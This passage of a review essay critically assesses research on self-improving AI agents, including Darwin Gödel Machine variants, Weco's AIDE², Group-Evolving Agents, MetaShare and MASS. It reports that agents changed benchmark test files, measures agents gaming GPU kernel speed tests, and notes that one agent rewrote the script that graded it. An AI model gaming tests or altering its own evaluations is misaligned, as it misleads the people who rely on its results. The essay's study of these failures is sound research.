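The difference probably lies in how much help the editor gets. The hyperagent's one-line starting prompt gives almost none, while the Darwin Gödel Machine provides a detailed diagnosis prompt. Yang and colleagues' system gives even more help. It sorts each failure into a category, suggests which part of the scaffold to change, and requires the editor to name the tasks the edit should fix. With that help, even a 20-billion-parameter model wrote useful edits, although the same model wrote broken ones in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Yang and colleagues accept that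 an editor needs some minimum ability, and the failures Roesner and Kohno reported suggest that it needs more when it gets less help.

The edits also help explain why strong editors gained so little. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came from preventing avoidable mistakes. The benchmark applies its own hidden tests to each submission, so an agent that has changed the test files causes a conflict and scores zero, even if its fix is correct. Among 256 tasks that the agents solved more often after the edits, the original agent had changed test files in 81%. A one-sentence instruction not to change test files fixes this, and a weak model can write it as well as a strong one.

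Yang and colleagues also tested whether their system could learn something that is not already common practice. They made the usual test command fail with an error message that named the remedy. The system never recorded the remedy and instead wrote its usual advice about checking one's work. They concluded that the system recalls good practice, and they found no evidence that it discovers new facts about its environment. The hyperagents' tracker, notes and search rules are also standard techniques, which is consistent with recall.

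These findings suggest that imp@50 jumped so much because self-modification produced a meta agent that checked results, which nothing had told the initial one to do. Checking results helped greatly on a task where the first fault was easy to see and fix. Once a meta agent checks results, further improvements to its editing seem to bring much smaller gains, at least on these benchmarks, which would explain why fresh hyperagents caught up.

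### Self-editing from a competent start

The next thing to test is whether an editor that already works well benefits from rewriting itself. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, did this with Meta-Harness, an existing system whose editor reads records of failed tasks before it changes a scaffold. They let the editor rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes, and in some runs they also let it try out a draft on a training task before submitting it. The table gives scores on 108 new bug-fixing tasks, where the starting agent scored 34.0%:

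| | Fixed editor | Editor that rewrites itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot test drafts | 39.2% | 31.8% |
| Can test drafts | 39.8% | 41.1% |

Self-editing removed the whole gain when the editor had no way to test drafts. The editor wrote untested lessons into its own instructions, and none of the scaffolds it produced beat the original on the validation tasks, so the system returned the original. The 31.8% is therefore a second measurement of the agent that had scored 34.0%.

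The same agent's score differed by 2.2 points between two measurements. Self-editing with tests beat a fixed editor with tests by only 1.2 points, with one run of each, so the difference could be noise. Wang, Ge and colleagues correctly present it as the best result of the comparison, but it doesn't show that self-editing helped a competent editor. The harm from self-editing without tests is easier to believe, since no round produced an improvement.

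Hyperagents avoid some of this danger because the archive keeps earlier versions, so a meta agent that misleads itself need not ruin the whole run. But edits are scored only after they are finished, and the relevant evidence about an edit to the meta agent comes a generation later, from the quality of the edited agent's children.

A direct test of recursion would give meta agents from successive points in a run, such as rounds 25, 50, 75 and 100, the same working task agent and the same token budget. If imp@k kept rising from one meta agent to the next, the system would be getting better at improving beyond the initial repair. Zhang and colleagues report imp@50 only for the initial meta agent and for one selected from each run, so their results can show that it rose but not whether it kept rising during the run.

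## AIDE², an agent that rewrites a research agent

Weco AI, which sells an agent for running machine learning experiments, has run the closest thing to such a test. In 2026 it had one agent rewrite another for eight days, then replaced the rewriter with one of the rewritten agents. It announced the system, AIDE², in July. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) summarises the announcement, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account with revised figures.

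### The two loops

The inner loop runs a version of AIDE, Weco's research agent. Jiang, Weco's chief executive, explains in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* that AIDE treats machine learning engineering as a search through a tree of programs. Given a task such as predicting sales from past records, it drafts some programs, runs them, repairs those that crash and tries to improve the best ones until its budget runs out.

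The outer loop does the same kind of search, but it tries to improve the inner agent's code. At each step, the outer agent rewrites part of that code, such as the search procedure or the prompts. The new version then works through tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and scaffold engineering. The outer agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agents used Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which matched larger models on these tasks and allowed many more experiments for the same money.

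Every new version gets a public score, which the agents can see, and a private grade, which they can't. AIDE² uses only the private grade to decide whether to keep the version. If that grade beats the best so far, the version becomes the incumbent, and the next rewrite starts from it. Using the private grade changes which versions are kept, because about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score.

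AIDE² always builds on the incumbent, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine branches from an archive. One lucky grade can therefore send the rest of an AIDE² run in the wrong direction, as Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge.

The AIDE² paper describes the system as changing its own code, but the outer agent stayed the same throughout the run. In hyperagent terms, the outer agent was a fixed meta agent.

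### Seven accepted versions

The main run took 100 outer steps over eight days, with nobody intervening. It accepted seven successive versions.

That count is weak evidence of progress. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how many changes a loop like this would accept if scores differed only by chance. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting agent, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on. Adding these chances over 99 proposals gives an expected 4.2 accepted changes. On the same assumptions, the loop would accept seven or more of 100 proposals about one time in nine.

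Tests outside the loop are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues compared the starting agent, AIDE0, with two accepted versions, AIDE47 and AIDE85. They also tested AIDE-human, the version that Weco's staff had tuned by hand for about two years. The July report used three outside benchmarks, and the later paper added a fourth:

- ALE-Bench has programming contest problems in which the aim is a good solution, not a perfect one.
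- MLE-Bench has machine learning competitions, scored by percentile.
- WeatherBench 2 asks the agent to improve a physics-based weather forecasting program, a kind of task absent from the selection set.
- FML-Bench, the later addition, has 18 machine learning research tasks.

Each run could spend $5 on the first two benchmarks and $15 on the weather task. On FML-Bench the limit was 100 steps, whatever they cost. The table gives average scores with their standard errors:

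| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE0 | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both accepted versions clearly beat the starting agent on three of the benchmarks, so the run did produce better research agents. (The weather result rests on three runs of one task, and the starting agent's runs varied enormously.)

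The lead over AIDE-human is less consistent. It is large on ALE-Bench, but AIDE-human did no better than the starting agent there, so Weco's two years of tuning had apparently helped with other tasks. On MLE-Bench, AIDE47's lead is probably real, but AIDE85's could be due to chance. The weather result could depend on one or two bad runs by AIDE-human, and the three agents tied on FML-Bench.

The type of budget may help explain the tie. The new versions use much shorter prompts than AIDE-human, so they can run more steps when the limit is in dollars. FML-Bench gave every agent the same number of steps, so shorter prompts could not give them extra ones.

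Most of the improvement also came early. AIDE47 was already the incumbent after 50 steps, and only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose between AIDE47 and AIDE85. Improvement showed no sign of speeding up on the outside tests during the run.

Summing this up as eight days against two years is misleading. The agent in the outer loop was apparently AIDE-human itself, since Weco later used AIDE-human to represent the agent that had discovered the new versions. If so, the eight days relied on the two years of human work, and on a language model that did not exist for most of that time.

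### What the outer agent changed

AIDE0 nearly always tries to improve its best program so far, so almost everything it writes may descend from a single draft. AIDE85 divides its drafts among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". It usually chooses the next strategy with the same upper confidence bound rule that the hyperagents rediscovered. Every five steps, it also continues the best program under a different strategy. This lets it keep its best program and still change approach when the current one stops producing gains.

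The other large change was to memory. AIDE0 puts every earlier program and its output into each prompt, so its prompts keep growing. Five of its runs on FML-Bench ended early because the prompt no longer fit in the model's context window. AIDE85 uses a short summary instead. If at least 15% of recent programs have failed, it adds up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, AIDE0's prompts were 7 times as long as AIDE85's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times as long on ALE-Bench.

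As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, some of the gain came from fixing an obvious weakness in the starting agent. But the new search procedure is a more substantial change than a better file editor, and the outer agent rejected many reasonable alternatives before settling on it. Separate populations of programs that exchange members, tournaments judged by a language model, and majority votes among solutions all lowered the grade.

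The new scaffold also helped models that weren't used in the search. With a larger budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash in AIDE85 scored 1858 on ALE-Bench, compared with 1796 for Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 in AIDE0. On MLE-Bench, AIDE85 made no clear difference to Fable 5's score, possibly because a good scaffold matters less there once the model is strong enough.

Srikanth and colleagues say that the evolved agents are hard to interpret and that some of their code may do nothing. That would make the agents awkward to maintain in a product.

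### Less gaming on GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs an operation on a graphics processor. Agents can game a kernel speed test by writing code that is fast on the test input but slow or broken in real use. Srikanth and colleagues measured this with tasks from KernelBench, which the loop had not used. Each agent tried to speed up kernels in an isolated test, and the researchers then put the resulting kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as gamed if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but then crashed in training or lost over half of its speedup.

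In the July report, the rate was 63% for AIDE0, 42% for AIDE-human and 34% for AIDE85. The revised figures are 55%, 39% and 32%. Out of 38 cases, the revised count falls from about 21 for AIDE0 to 12 for AIDE85, which is probably more than chance. The three-case gap between AIDE85 and AIDE-human could easily be noise. The measure also doesn't distinguish a deliberate trick from an honest optimization that failed to carry over.

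Noqta attributes the fall to three defences that AIDE² added without any instruction to do so. Srikanth and colleagues are more careful and say that they can't tell which rewrites were responsible. Their own checks make two of the three unlikely:

- AIDE85 penalizes programs whose scores are far from the median of the top candidates, to avoid picking a lucky one. When the researchers replayed this rule on the held-out runs, it had never changed the choice.
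- AIDE85 asks the model to try again if its code is under 40 characters long. This catches empty answers but not a working kernel that games the test.
- AIDE85 tells the model in every coding prompt that hidden data will decide the score, and that it should prefer approaches that generalize.

The instruction is the most plausible of the three, although the new search procedure may have helped too. The private grade could explain why such an instruction was kept, since a version that improved only the public score would have been rejected. Nobody has tested this by rerunning AIDE² with acceptance based on public scores.

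One of AIDE85's changes affected the evaluation. A scoring script failed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the change fixed this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair was legitimate, but it may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research. It also shows that the agent had some influence over the evaluation.

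### Net gains and ignition

Weco's July report ranks self-improving systems by level. A system reaches Level 1, "Net Positive", if it makes a sustained series of improvements that carry over to new tasks and hold up against a fair human baseline on a fixed budget. Weco says that AIDE² reached Level 1 but not Level 2, "Ignition", which requires the improved agent to be a better improver than its predecessor. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) also mentions a Level 3, which is equally unproven.

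A system can reach Level 1 with an outer agent that never changes, so Level 1 does not require recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, even though Weco uses that term for it.

Weco had a good reason to hope for Level 2. AIDE² selects agents for their performance at research tasks rather than at fixing bugs, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Some of those research tasks involve improving scaffolds, which is the outer agent's job.

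To find out, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call the ignition test. They started six runs from the same inner agent, AIDE47. The outer agent was AIDE47 itself in three runs and AIDE-human in the other three. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the outer agent was the only difference between the two groups. The test resembles the imp@k test for hyperagents, but has the advantage that the agent to be improved already worked well.

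The runs with AIDE47 in the outer loop ended with an average private grade of 0.780, and those with AIDE-human ended at 0.782. AIDE47 got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human. If that difference is real, AIDE47 makes improvements about twice as fast. But there were only three runs of each, and the runs varied a lot. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say only that AIDE47 was not obviously worse.

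Even a clear win for AIDE47 could have shown only that it should be the outer agent, not that self-modification had made it better in that role. AIDE47 descends from AIDE0 rather than AIDE-human, so Weco would also need runs with AIDE0 in the outer loop to show that improvement. The test also measured success by the same private grade that selected the versions. Srikanth and colleagues say that more runs, with outside benchmarks for each final agent, would be prohibitively expensive.

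The endpoints may also be equal because Gemini 3 Flash limits how well any scaffold can perform on these tasks. If so, the speed of improvement is more informative, and a better test would fix in advance how to measure it.

### Other tests of the improver

Few researchers have tried anything similar. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems that had appeared by mid-October 2026. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting points and with equal budgets. Most of the others used looser comparisons, such as a full run in which the improver changed against one in which it stayed fixed.

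*SelfSearch* (2026), a system that lets coding agents revise themselves without using test scores as a reward, is a recent example of the looser kind. When it kept the initial agent as the editor in every round, the average score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model, though with GPT the fixed editor did slightly better in one lineage. Chen and colleagues explain that such results are inconclusive because the two editors soon have different agents to work on, and one agent may be easier to improve than the other.

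No group outside Weco appears to have repeated the eight-day run or the ignition test. The survey *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the run among "empirically documented results", but cites only Weco's paper for it.

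## Agents that share lessons with each other

AIDE² builds every new version on a single incumbent. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps many lineages in its archive, but each develops separately. When the system edits an agent, the model that diagnoses failures receives only that agent's code and logs. If one lineage builds a good debugging tool and another finds a better way to run tests, an agent can have both only if its lineage reinvents the one it lacks. If the system stops choosing parents from a lineage, new agents no longer inherit that lineage's inventions.

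When lineages don't share their failures, ten of them may try the same bad idea, and each will need a round of testing to find out that it is bad. Hyperagents can open the files of any earlier agent, but their starting prompt doesn't mention those files. An agent that did open them would have to work out from long edits and logs which change had mattered.

### How Group-Evolving Agents work

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) makes a group of agents the unit that evolves. In each round, the system picks two parents from the archive, pools what is known about them and produces two children.

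The system looks for parents that score well and also solve different tasks from the other agents. It compares two agents by the tasks they solved:

distance = 1 − (tasks both solved) / √(tasks one solved × tasks the other solved)

If two agents solved 25 tasks each and had 20 of them in common, the distance between them is 1 − 20/25 = 0.2. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. The system then ranks all agents by success rate × √novelty. For example:

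| Agent | Success rate | Novelty | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Here the system would choose B and C and pass over the agent with the highest success rate. Under this formula, an agent with four times the novelty of another needs only half its success rate to score the same, though Weng and colleagues describe novelty as a mild bias. The system always takes the top two agents, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine draws its parents at random. The system also doesn't count an agent's children, although children that solve the same tasks as their parent reduce its novelty.

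Each parent then contributes four things to a shared pool:

- every edit to its scaffold so far
- its attempted fix for one task that it failed, picked at random
- the log of that attempt, including the tools it used
- the test result

OpenAI's o1 reads the whole pool and writes instructions for each parent, which edits a copy of its own code to produce a child. Each child starts from one parent's code but can take ideas from both. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child joins the archive if it runs and can still do basic programming.

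Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine shows its editor two attempts at once, which sometimes lets it pass a behaviour between lineages in a more targeted way. When it compares two agents on the same task and only one solved it, the system edits the agent that failed. The child stays in that agent's lineage but can copy what the other agent did right.

In all of these systems, the agents cooperate only to improve and do their test tasks alone, so the systems don't address how to design a team for a joint task. Weng and his co-author Xin Eric Wang told VentureBeat that a user would deploy a single evolved agent.

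### Results with the same number of agents

Weng and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench Verified, each system produced 60 agents, the group system in 30 rounds and the Darwin Gödel Machine in 60. Both used the same language models on the same schedule and cost about $13,000.

| | Group-Evolving Agents | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 71.0% | 56.7% |
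| SWE-bench Verified, fifth-best agent | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Polyglot, best agent | 88.3% | 68.3% |

The scores had started at 20.0% on SWE-bench and 38.2% on Polyglot. Some of the rise came from a stronger model rather than better scaffolds, since both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through. The switch doesn't explain the difference between the systems, because both switched.

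The lead is large, but it appears to rest on one run of each system. In He's simulations of the original Darwin Gödel Machine, two runs of the same system could easily differ by 14 points. The two top SWE-bench scores also seem to come from different sets of tasks, since 56.7% is possible on 60 tasks but not on the full 500, while 71.0% is possible on the full 500 but not on 60.

The comparison doesn't isolate sharing either, because the systems also choose parents differently. Running the group system with the same parents, but showing each parent only its own records, would measure the effect of sharing.

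Weng and colleagues also compare their agents with the best human-designed agents, which scored 71.8% on SWE-bench and 52.0% on Polyglot. The human-designed agents used GPT-5, so the comparison reflects differences in the model as well as the scaffold.

### Tools from different lineages

Weng and colleagues found more direct evidence that their best agent combined discoveries from several lineages. They identified nine tools that had driven the improvement on SWE-bench. The agent had eight of them, five of which had come from different parents. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had only five of the nine. Other branches of that run had found the missing four, one of them as early as round 9, but the tools never reached the best lineage.

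The best agent in the group system also had 17 ancestors, compared with 9 for its rival. This count is less informative, because a child that learns from two parents collects ancestors faster whether or not it uses what they contribute.

In another test, Weng and colleagues put bugs into an agent's scaffold by hand. The broken agent took 1.4 rounds on average to repair the bug when it evolved in a group with a healthy agent, compared with 5 rounds when it evolved alone. The healthy agent came from the same parent group, so o1 may have learned from that agent's records what the working code looked like. That would make the repair easier, but sharing is meant to provide this kind of help.

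### What MetaShare records

Group-Evolving Agents pass on raw material, such as edits and logs, and a model works out what helped. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shares short conclusions instead. The system is built on hyperagents and, after each test, records what the meta agent changed and how the score moved.

Suppose a meta agent tells a paper reviewer to reject by default, and accuracy falls from 0.61 to 0.57. The record would contain:

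- the edit itself
- its type, such as prompt engineering, tool creation or memory
- a description of one or two sentences
- the two scores and the change, −0.04
- the task, the generation and the parent it came from

A language model chooses the type from a list of six and writes the description. Bhutani and colleagues did not check how accurate it is. If the model fails to give a valid type, the system files the edit under "structural refactor" without reporting an error.

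Before the next edit, the system retrieves two sets of records. The first set holds up to five changes that raised the score, for the meta agent to adopt or adapt. To keep this set varied, the system first takes the best record of each type and leaves out near-duplicates. The second set holds up to five changes that lowered the score or left it the same, starting with the worst, and is labeled as changes to avoid. The system excludes records of the current parent's own edits from both sets, so the advice comes from elsewhere in the archive.

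The pool holds up to 100 records, a limit that only the longest runs reach. When it is full, the system deletes the record with the lowest change in score. This is an odd choice because the worst failures are the ones it would otherwise show as warnings.

### The auditor and the gate

Showing agents what worked can lead them all to do the same thing. To counter this, another language model, the auditor, looks every ten generations for kinds of change that no agent has tried. It sees the lines of code each edit added, the type of edit and the change in score, but not the task. Before the auditor reads the code, a program removes task names, programming languages, file extensions and phrases such as "12/60". A similar filter checks the auditor's answer. If the answer contains a forbidden phrase, the auditor gets one more try, and if that also fails, the system discards the answer.

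The auditor's blindness is meant to stop answers or hints about the test from leaking into the agents. It also means that the auditor can't judge whether the missing kinds of change it lists would suit the task, but the meta agents must still try something from the list.

Three copies of the meta agent then propose edits, with different amounts of randomness in the model's output. A fixed program, the gate, checks four things:

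1. The edit applies cleanly to the parent's code.
2. It changes at least one of the two main agent files.
3. Those files still compile.
4. It adds and removes between 5 and 300 lines in them.

If several edits pass, the system picks one at random. No model predicts which edit is best, so the meta agents can't tailor their edits to a judge, but the system may pick a poor edit over a good one. An edit that passes may also create other files that the gate never compiles or measures, so the gate isn't a security barrier.

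### One record from proposal to reuse

Bhutani and colleagues trace one record through a Polyglot run. After its first 19 generations, the agents had not solved a single exercise. The last ten edits, which came from seven different lineages, had all added the same technique of having the model answer several times and taking a vote.

In generation 20, the auditor noted the heavy use of voting and listed eight missing kinds of change. The first was "Dynamic Model Selection", or choosing a language model to suit each task. Two of the three meta agents wrote code for that, and the third wrote code to split a task into parts. All three edits passed the gate, and the random draw picked one of the model selectors. The score on 60 exercises went from 0 to 0.5.

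The system then wrote a record that listed a change of +0.500 and credited it to a "dynamic model routing system". In later generations, the meta agents' context began with the auditor's order to try something on its list, followed by this record as the only success, and then a list of things to avoid.

But the record may not describe the real cause. In practice the new code just switched models, sending the Polyglot exercises to GPT-4o-mini instead of o3-mini. o3-mini was capable of the task, because agents using it solved over 20 of the same exercises in other runs. Something else about this agent probably kept its score at zero, and switching models avoided the problem. If an agent in another lineage copied the routing, it would be adopting a workaround for a fault it might not have.

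The list of failures in this run was worse because it included an early edit that encouraged step-by-step reasoning. That edit had left the score at 0, like everything else. When an agent solves nothing, useful and useless edits both score 0, and the system lists both as failures for later agents to avoid.

The list also did little to stop the repetition. All 19 changes in score were zero, so no failure ranked as worse than another. Bhutani and colleagues reproduce the context from shortly after generation 20, and all five failures in it date from the first six generations. None is among the ten voting edits that the agents most needed to hear about.

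### Higher scores in fewer generations

Across the runs, MetaShare scored higher than ordinary hyperagents on every task. The table gives medians of five runs and shows where the hyperagents' scores came from:

| Task | Hyperagents | MetaShare | Source of the hyperagent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.71 | 0.79 | Original paper |
| Robot rewards | 0.37 | 0.40 | Original paper |
| Maths grading, fresh start | 0.61 | 0.64 | Original paper |
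| Maths grading, with transfer | 0.64 | 0.70 | Original paper |
| Maths grading, full benchmark | 0.60 | 0.67 | Original paper |
| Polyglot | 0.28 | 0.34 | New runs |
| Audit risk | 0.45 | 0.55 | New runs |

Most of the baseline figures are therefore copied. The data and models were the same, but the original hyperagents did not have to pass the gate, and any other difference in the setup would help or hurt MetaShare in the comparison. The lead in paper review is eight papers out of 100, smaller than the spread among the original hyperagent runs. Bhutani and colleagues say many of the confidence intervals overlap.

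The new runs are better evidence, and those on Polyglot are more convincing than those on audit risk. Bhutani and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PwC, made the audit risk task from the filings of 15 of the firm's clients. The agent rates each group of accounts as high, medium or no risk on 15 factors. MetaShare gained ten points, but 675 of the 910 test labels are "none", so a program that always answered "none" would be right 74% of the time, much more often than either system was. The gain was also uneven, with accuracy on signs of fraud rising from 0.04 to 0.57 and accuracy on exposure to losses falling from 0.69 to 0.15.

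MetaShare found its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer generations than hyperagents did. In paper review, for example, it took 36 generations instead of 100. Bhutani and colleagues consider this speed the more robust result. A system that gets stuck early also finds its best agent early, so the number of generations MetaShare took to reach the hyperagents' final score would be more informative. However, MetaShare's higher scores make it unlikely that getting stuck explains its speed here.

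Running fewer generations doesn't always mean less computing, because each generation includes three proposed edits. MetaShare used fewer tokens than hyperagents on paper review (52 million versus 83 million) but more on maths grading (213 million versus 88 million).

The extra proposals did not raise the scores by themselves, though. In paper review, a version with three proposals and no shared records reached 0.72 on the validation papers. Adding the records raised this to 0.78, and adding the auditor raised it to 0.83. On Polyglot, three proposals without shared records scored 0.28, the same as a single proposal.

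MetaShare had a median of 91.7% on 60 Polyglot exercises, against 88.3% for Weng and colleagues' Group-Evolving Agents with the same language model, a difference of two exercises. Weng and colleagues' agent started from 38%, while MetaShare's started from zero. Bhutani and colleagues reasonably call the systems competitive and don't claim that MetaShare is better.

### The test with shuffled failures

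A list of failures might help only because it makes the prompt longer or reminds the meta agent to be careful. To check this, Bhutani and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among all the records of changes that hadn't helped. Suppose one record shows that rejecting by default lowered the score by 8 points, and another shows that a longer prompt made no difference. After shuffling, the longer prompt might appear next to the 8-point loss. The list keeps its format and approximate length, but the descriptions no longer match the results.

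With shuffled failures, the Polyglot score was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.39), compared with 0.45 (0.44 to 0.46) for the full system. So it does matter what the list contains. (Both figures are higher than the 0.34 in the table because these runs could switch to another model, as in the example above. Part of the gap may come from how early each run switched.)

The test shows less than it seems to, because the shuffled descriptions still come from changes that failed to help, and the advice to avoid them is mostly still sound. The meta agent loses only the information about which changes did the most damage. The result suggests that warnings about the worst failures are more useful than warnings about random ones. Bhutani and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether failures are worth sharing by leaving them out altogether, in paper review with one proposal per generation. The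 validation score was 0.69 with successes only and 0.73 with failures added, and the confidence intervals just touched.

### How sharing reduces variety

Lineages that read the same lessons tend to make the same edits, which reduces the variety that an archive is meant to preserve. *PACEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for program search, offers a reason. It reports that language models often propose ideas close to those already in their context.

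Weng and colleagues' results show some of this narrowing. The best agent in their group system had 17 ancestors, and the top five together had only 18, so they descended from nearly the same set. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent had 9 ancestors and the top five together had 16. The three best agents from the group system also began with the same three edits. Weng and colleagues are right that the strength of the top five is a sign that sharing improves the whole population, but those five agents are closely related.

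Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) measured the loss of diversity in *From Solo to Social Learning*. Groups of five agents rewrote their own instruction files over 49 rounds, and each agent could copy a file from another. With GPT-OSS-120B, a group's five final files descended from an average of 1 early revision, compared with 4.83 for five agents working alone. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the averages were 2.33 and 5.

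Copying didn't make up for this. When Jha and colleagues counted every token the groups used, the agents that could copy scored 0.1 points higher than solo agents with GPT-OSS and 1.0 point higher with GLM, and either difference could be due to chance. The GPT-OSS groups did use about a third fewer tokens over the whole run, partly because copied files didn't need to be evaluated again. These agents decided for themselves when to copy, whereas Group-Evolving Agents and MetaShare share in every round, so the result may not apply to those systems. But Jha and colleagues' comparison is a fairer test of sharing than Weng and colleagues', because only the ability to copy differed.

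In another experiment, each agent could look at exactly four files from its peers. GLM agents that spread these over the run finished 3.0 points above solo agents (standard error 1.1) and 2.4 points above agents that used all four in the first ten rounds. This is probably because agents need time alone to find something worth copying.

Research on people and on older search programs suggests the same. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of studies of animals, humans and machines, partially connected groups can innovate better than groups in which everyone can learn from everyone else. Too many links reduce the variety of solutions, while too few keep people from combining them. Programmers have long used "island models", described in *TIDE* (2026), in which populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members.

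Sharing can work very well when agents keep exploring on their own. In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four agents worked to speed up a program while sharing code, notes and tools through common folders. One group kept a folder of things that "NEVER worked". The agents cut the running time to 1,103 processor cycles, against 1,350 for one agent, and beat the best of four agents working separately. About two-thirds of the new records built on another agent's code. However, the four agents made 596 attempts and the single agent made only 56, so four separate runs of that length would have included far fewer attempts. The agents were also improving a program rather than themselves.

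How much an agent benefits from shared lessons may depend on how good it already is. *SAGE* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents from five model families either everyone's history or only their own, with the same amount of computing. The strongest agent gained nothing from its peers, while some agents that had stopped improving improved a lot. Filtered records and summaries often worked better than raw logs, which supports MetaShare's choice of short records.

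MetaShare doesn't seem to have narrowed the search on Polyglot. Over 100 generations, its agents solved a median of 27 different exercises out of 60 at some point, compared with 21 for ordinary hyperagents, and its worst run beat the hyperagents' best. The result might have been different without the auditor, given the ten voting edits in a row. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) gives the editor statistics on successes and failures from the whole population instead of records from a few parents.

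### How a mistake spreads

In an ordinary archive, a wrong conclusion harms one lineage, and the system can go back to another. Agents that share a pool of lessons lose that protection. Bhutani and colleagues acknowledge that sharing spreads errors as readily as improvements, and that a wrong label from the model that writes the records can mislead the whole population.

Noise makes such errors likely. MetaShare picks the records with the largest gains and losses, where luck has probably played the largest part. If 40 edits have no real effect and chance moves each score by about five points, the best of them will probably appear to gain about ten. The system would then recommend that edit to other lineages. Retesting promising records before sharing them would help, but testing already uses more resources than any other part of the search.

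A score can also be a poor guide to what is worth keeping. If an edit makes an agent check with a person before deleting files, and this slows the agent and lowers its score, MetaShare will record the edit as a failure and warn other lineages against it. Bhutani and colleagues suggest exempting some kinds of edit from the list of failures, or scoring them separately. Weng and Wang told VentureBeat that sharing may spread poor-quality experience in fields such as creative writing, where success is harder to measure.

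Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a faulty rule changes an agent's behaviour, the agent's logs record that behaviour, and a model that reads the logs writes the same rule again. *Memory Contagion* (2026) reports a related effect between agents, though not in every system. If an evaluator prefers long answers, the memories it helps create can lead a later agent to write long answers too, even though that agent's own evaluator has no such preference.

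Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's remedy is to store only the logs and results. When it seems useful for a new task, their agent draws fresh advice from these records, then discards the advice after the task. This beat storing lessons in all nine combinations of three language models and three benchmarks. On household tasks with Llama-4-Scout, for example, the success rate was 54.7%, compared with 42.7% for stored lessons. The logs can still carry an old mistake into new advice. Each agent in these experiments also used only its own memory, so the results don't show how well the method would limit the spread of a mistake in a pool that many lineages read.

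## Training one model on the work of a team

The agents in MetaShare keep their lessons as text, which the system has to put back into the prompt before every edit. Training can instead build lessons into the model's weights, so that the model applies them without needing them in the prompt. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines such training with a search for good teams. In this method, called MASS, a language model designs a team of copies of itself, and the team works on research tasks. The model is then trained on records of the best runs, and the retrained model designs the next teams.

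### One model in three roles

An agent that fixes bugs can run tests to check its fixes. A research report has no such test, and experts may be unable to judge it, or checking it may take too long. Lee and colleagues give the example of nuclear fusion, where one plasma study can take more than 120 million CPU-hours. If the strongest available model wrote the report, that model is also the best available judge of it and the best source of ideas for improving it.

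A model in this position tends to criticize its own work poorly, because whatever led it to a wrong conclusion can also lead it to approve that conclusion. MASS tries to avoid this by dividing the work among copies of the model. Checking only whether the training and test data overlap is much easier for a copy than judging whether its own long project is sound. However, all the copies share the model's gaps in knowledge.

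### How a cycle works

A workflow is a text description of the team that the system adds to the task prompt. It gives each worker a role, instructions and a contract stating what the worker must report back. It also sets the order in which the orchestrator, the copy that runs the team, calls the workers. The same group developed this format a few months earlier in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

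One task was to predict share prices from economic news. The search settled on an orchestrator and six workers, which collected data, built features, trained models, simulated trades, audited the results and wrote the report. The data worker's contract required it to confirm that the training and test periods didn't overlap. If the simulated strategy hardly traded, the orchestrator had to send the work back to the modelling worker.

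A full cycle has five steps:

1. The model proposes a workflow for a training task, and a team of copies carries it out.
2. The model compares the resulting files with those from the best workflow so far and gives its reasons. If it prefers the new files, the new workflow becomes the best.
3. The model reads these reasons and writes another workflow. The search repeats this about ten times for each task.
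4. The team runs the best workflow 18 more times, and the model compares the results in pairs. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into strengths, so that a result with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four.
5. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to imitate the 15 strongest runs on each task.

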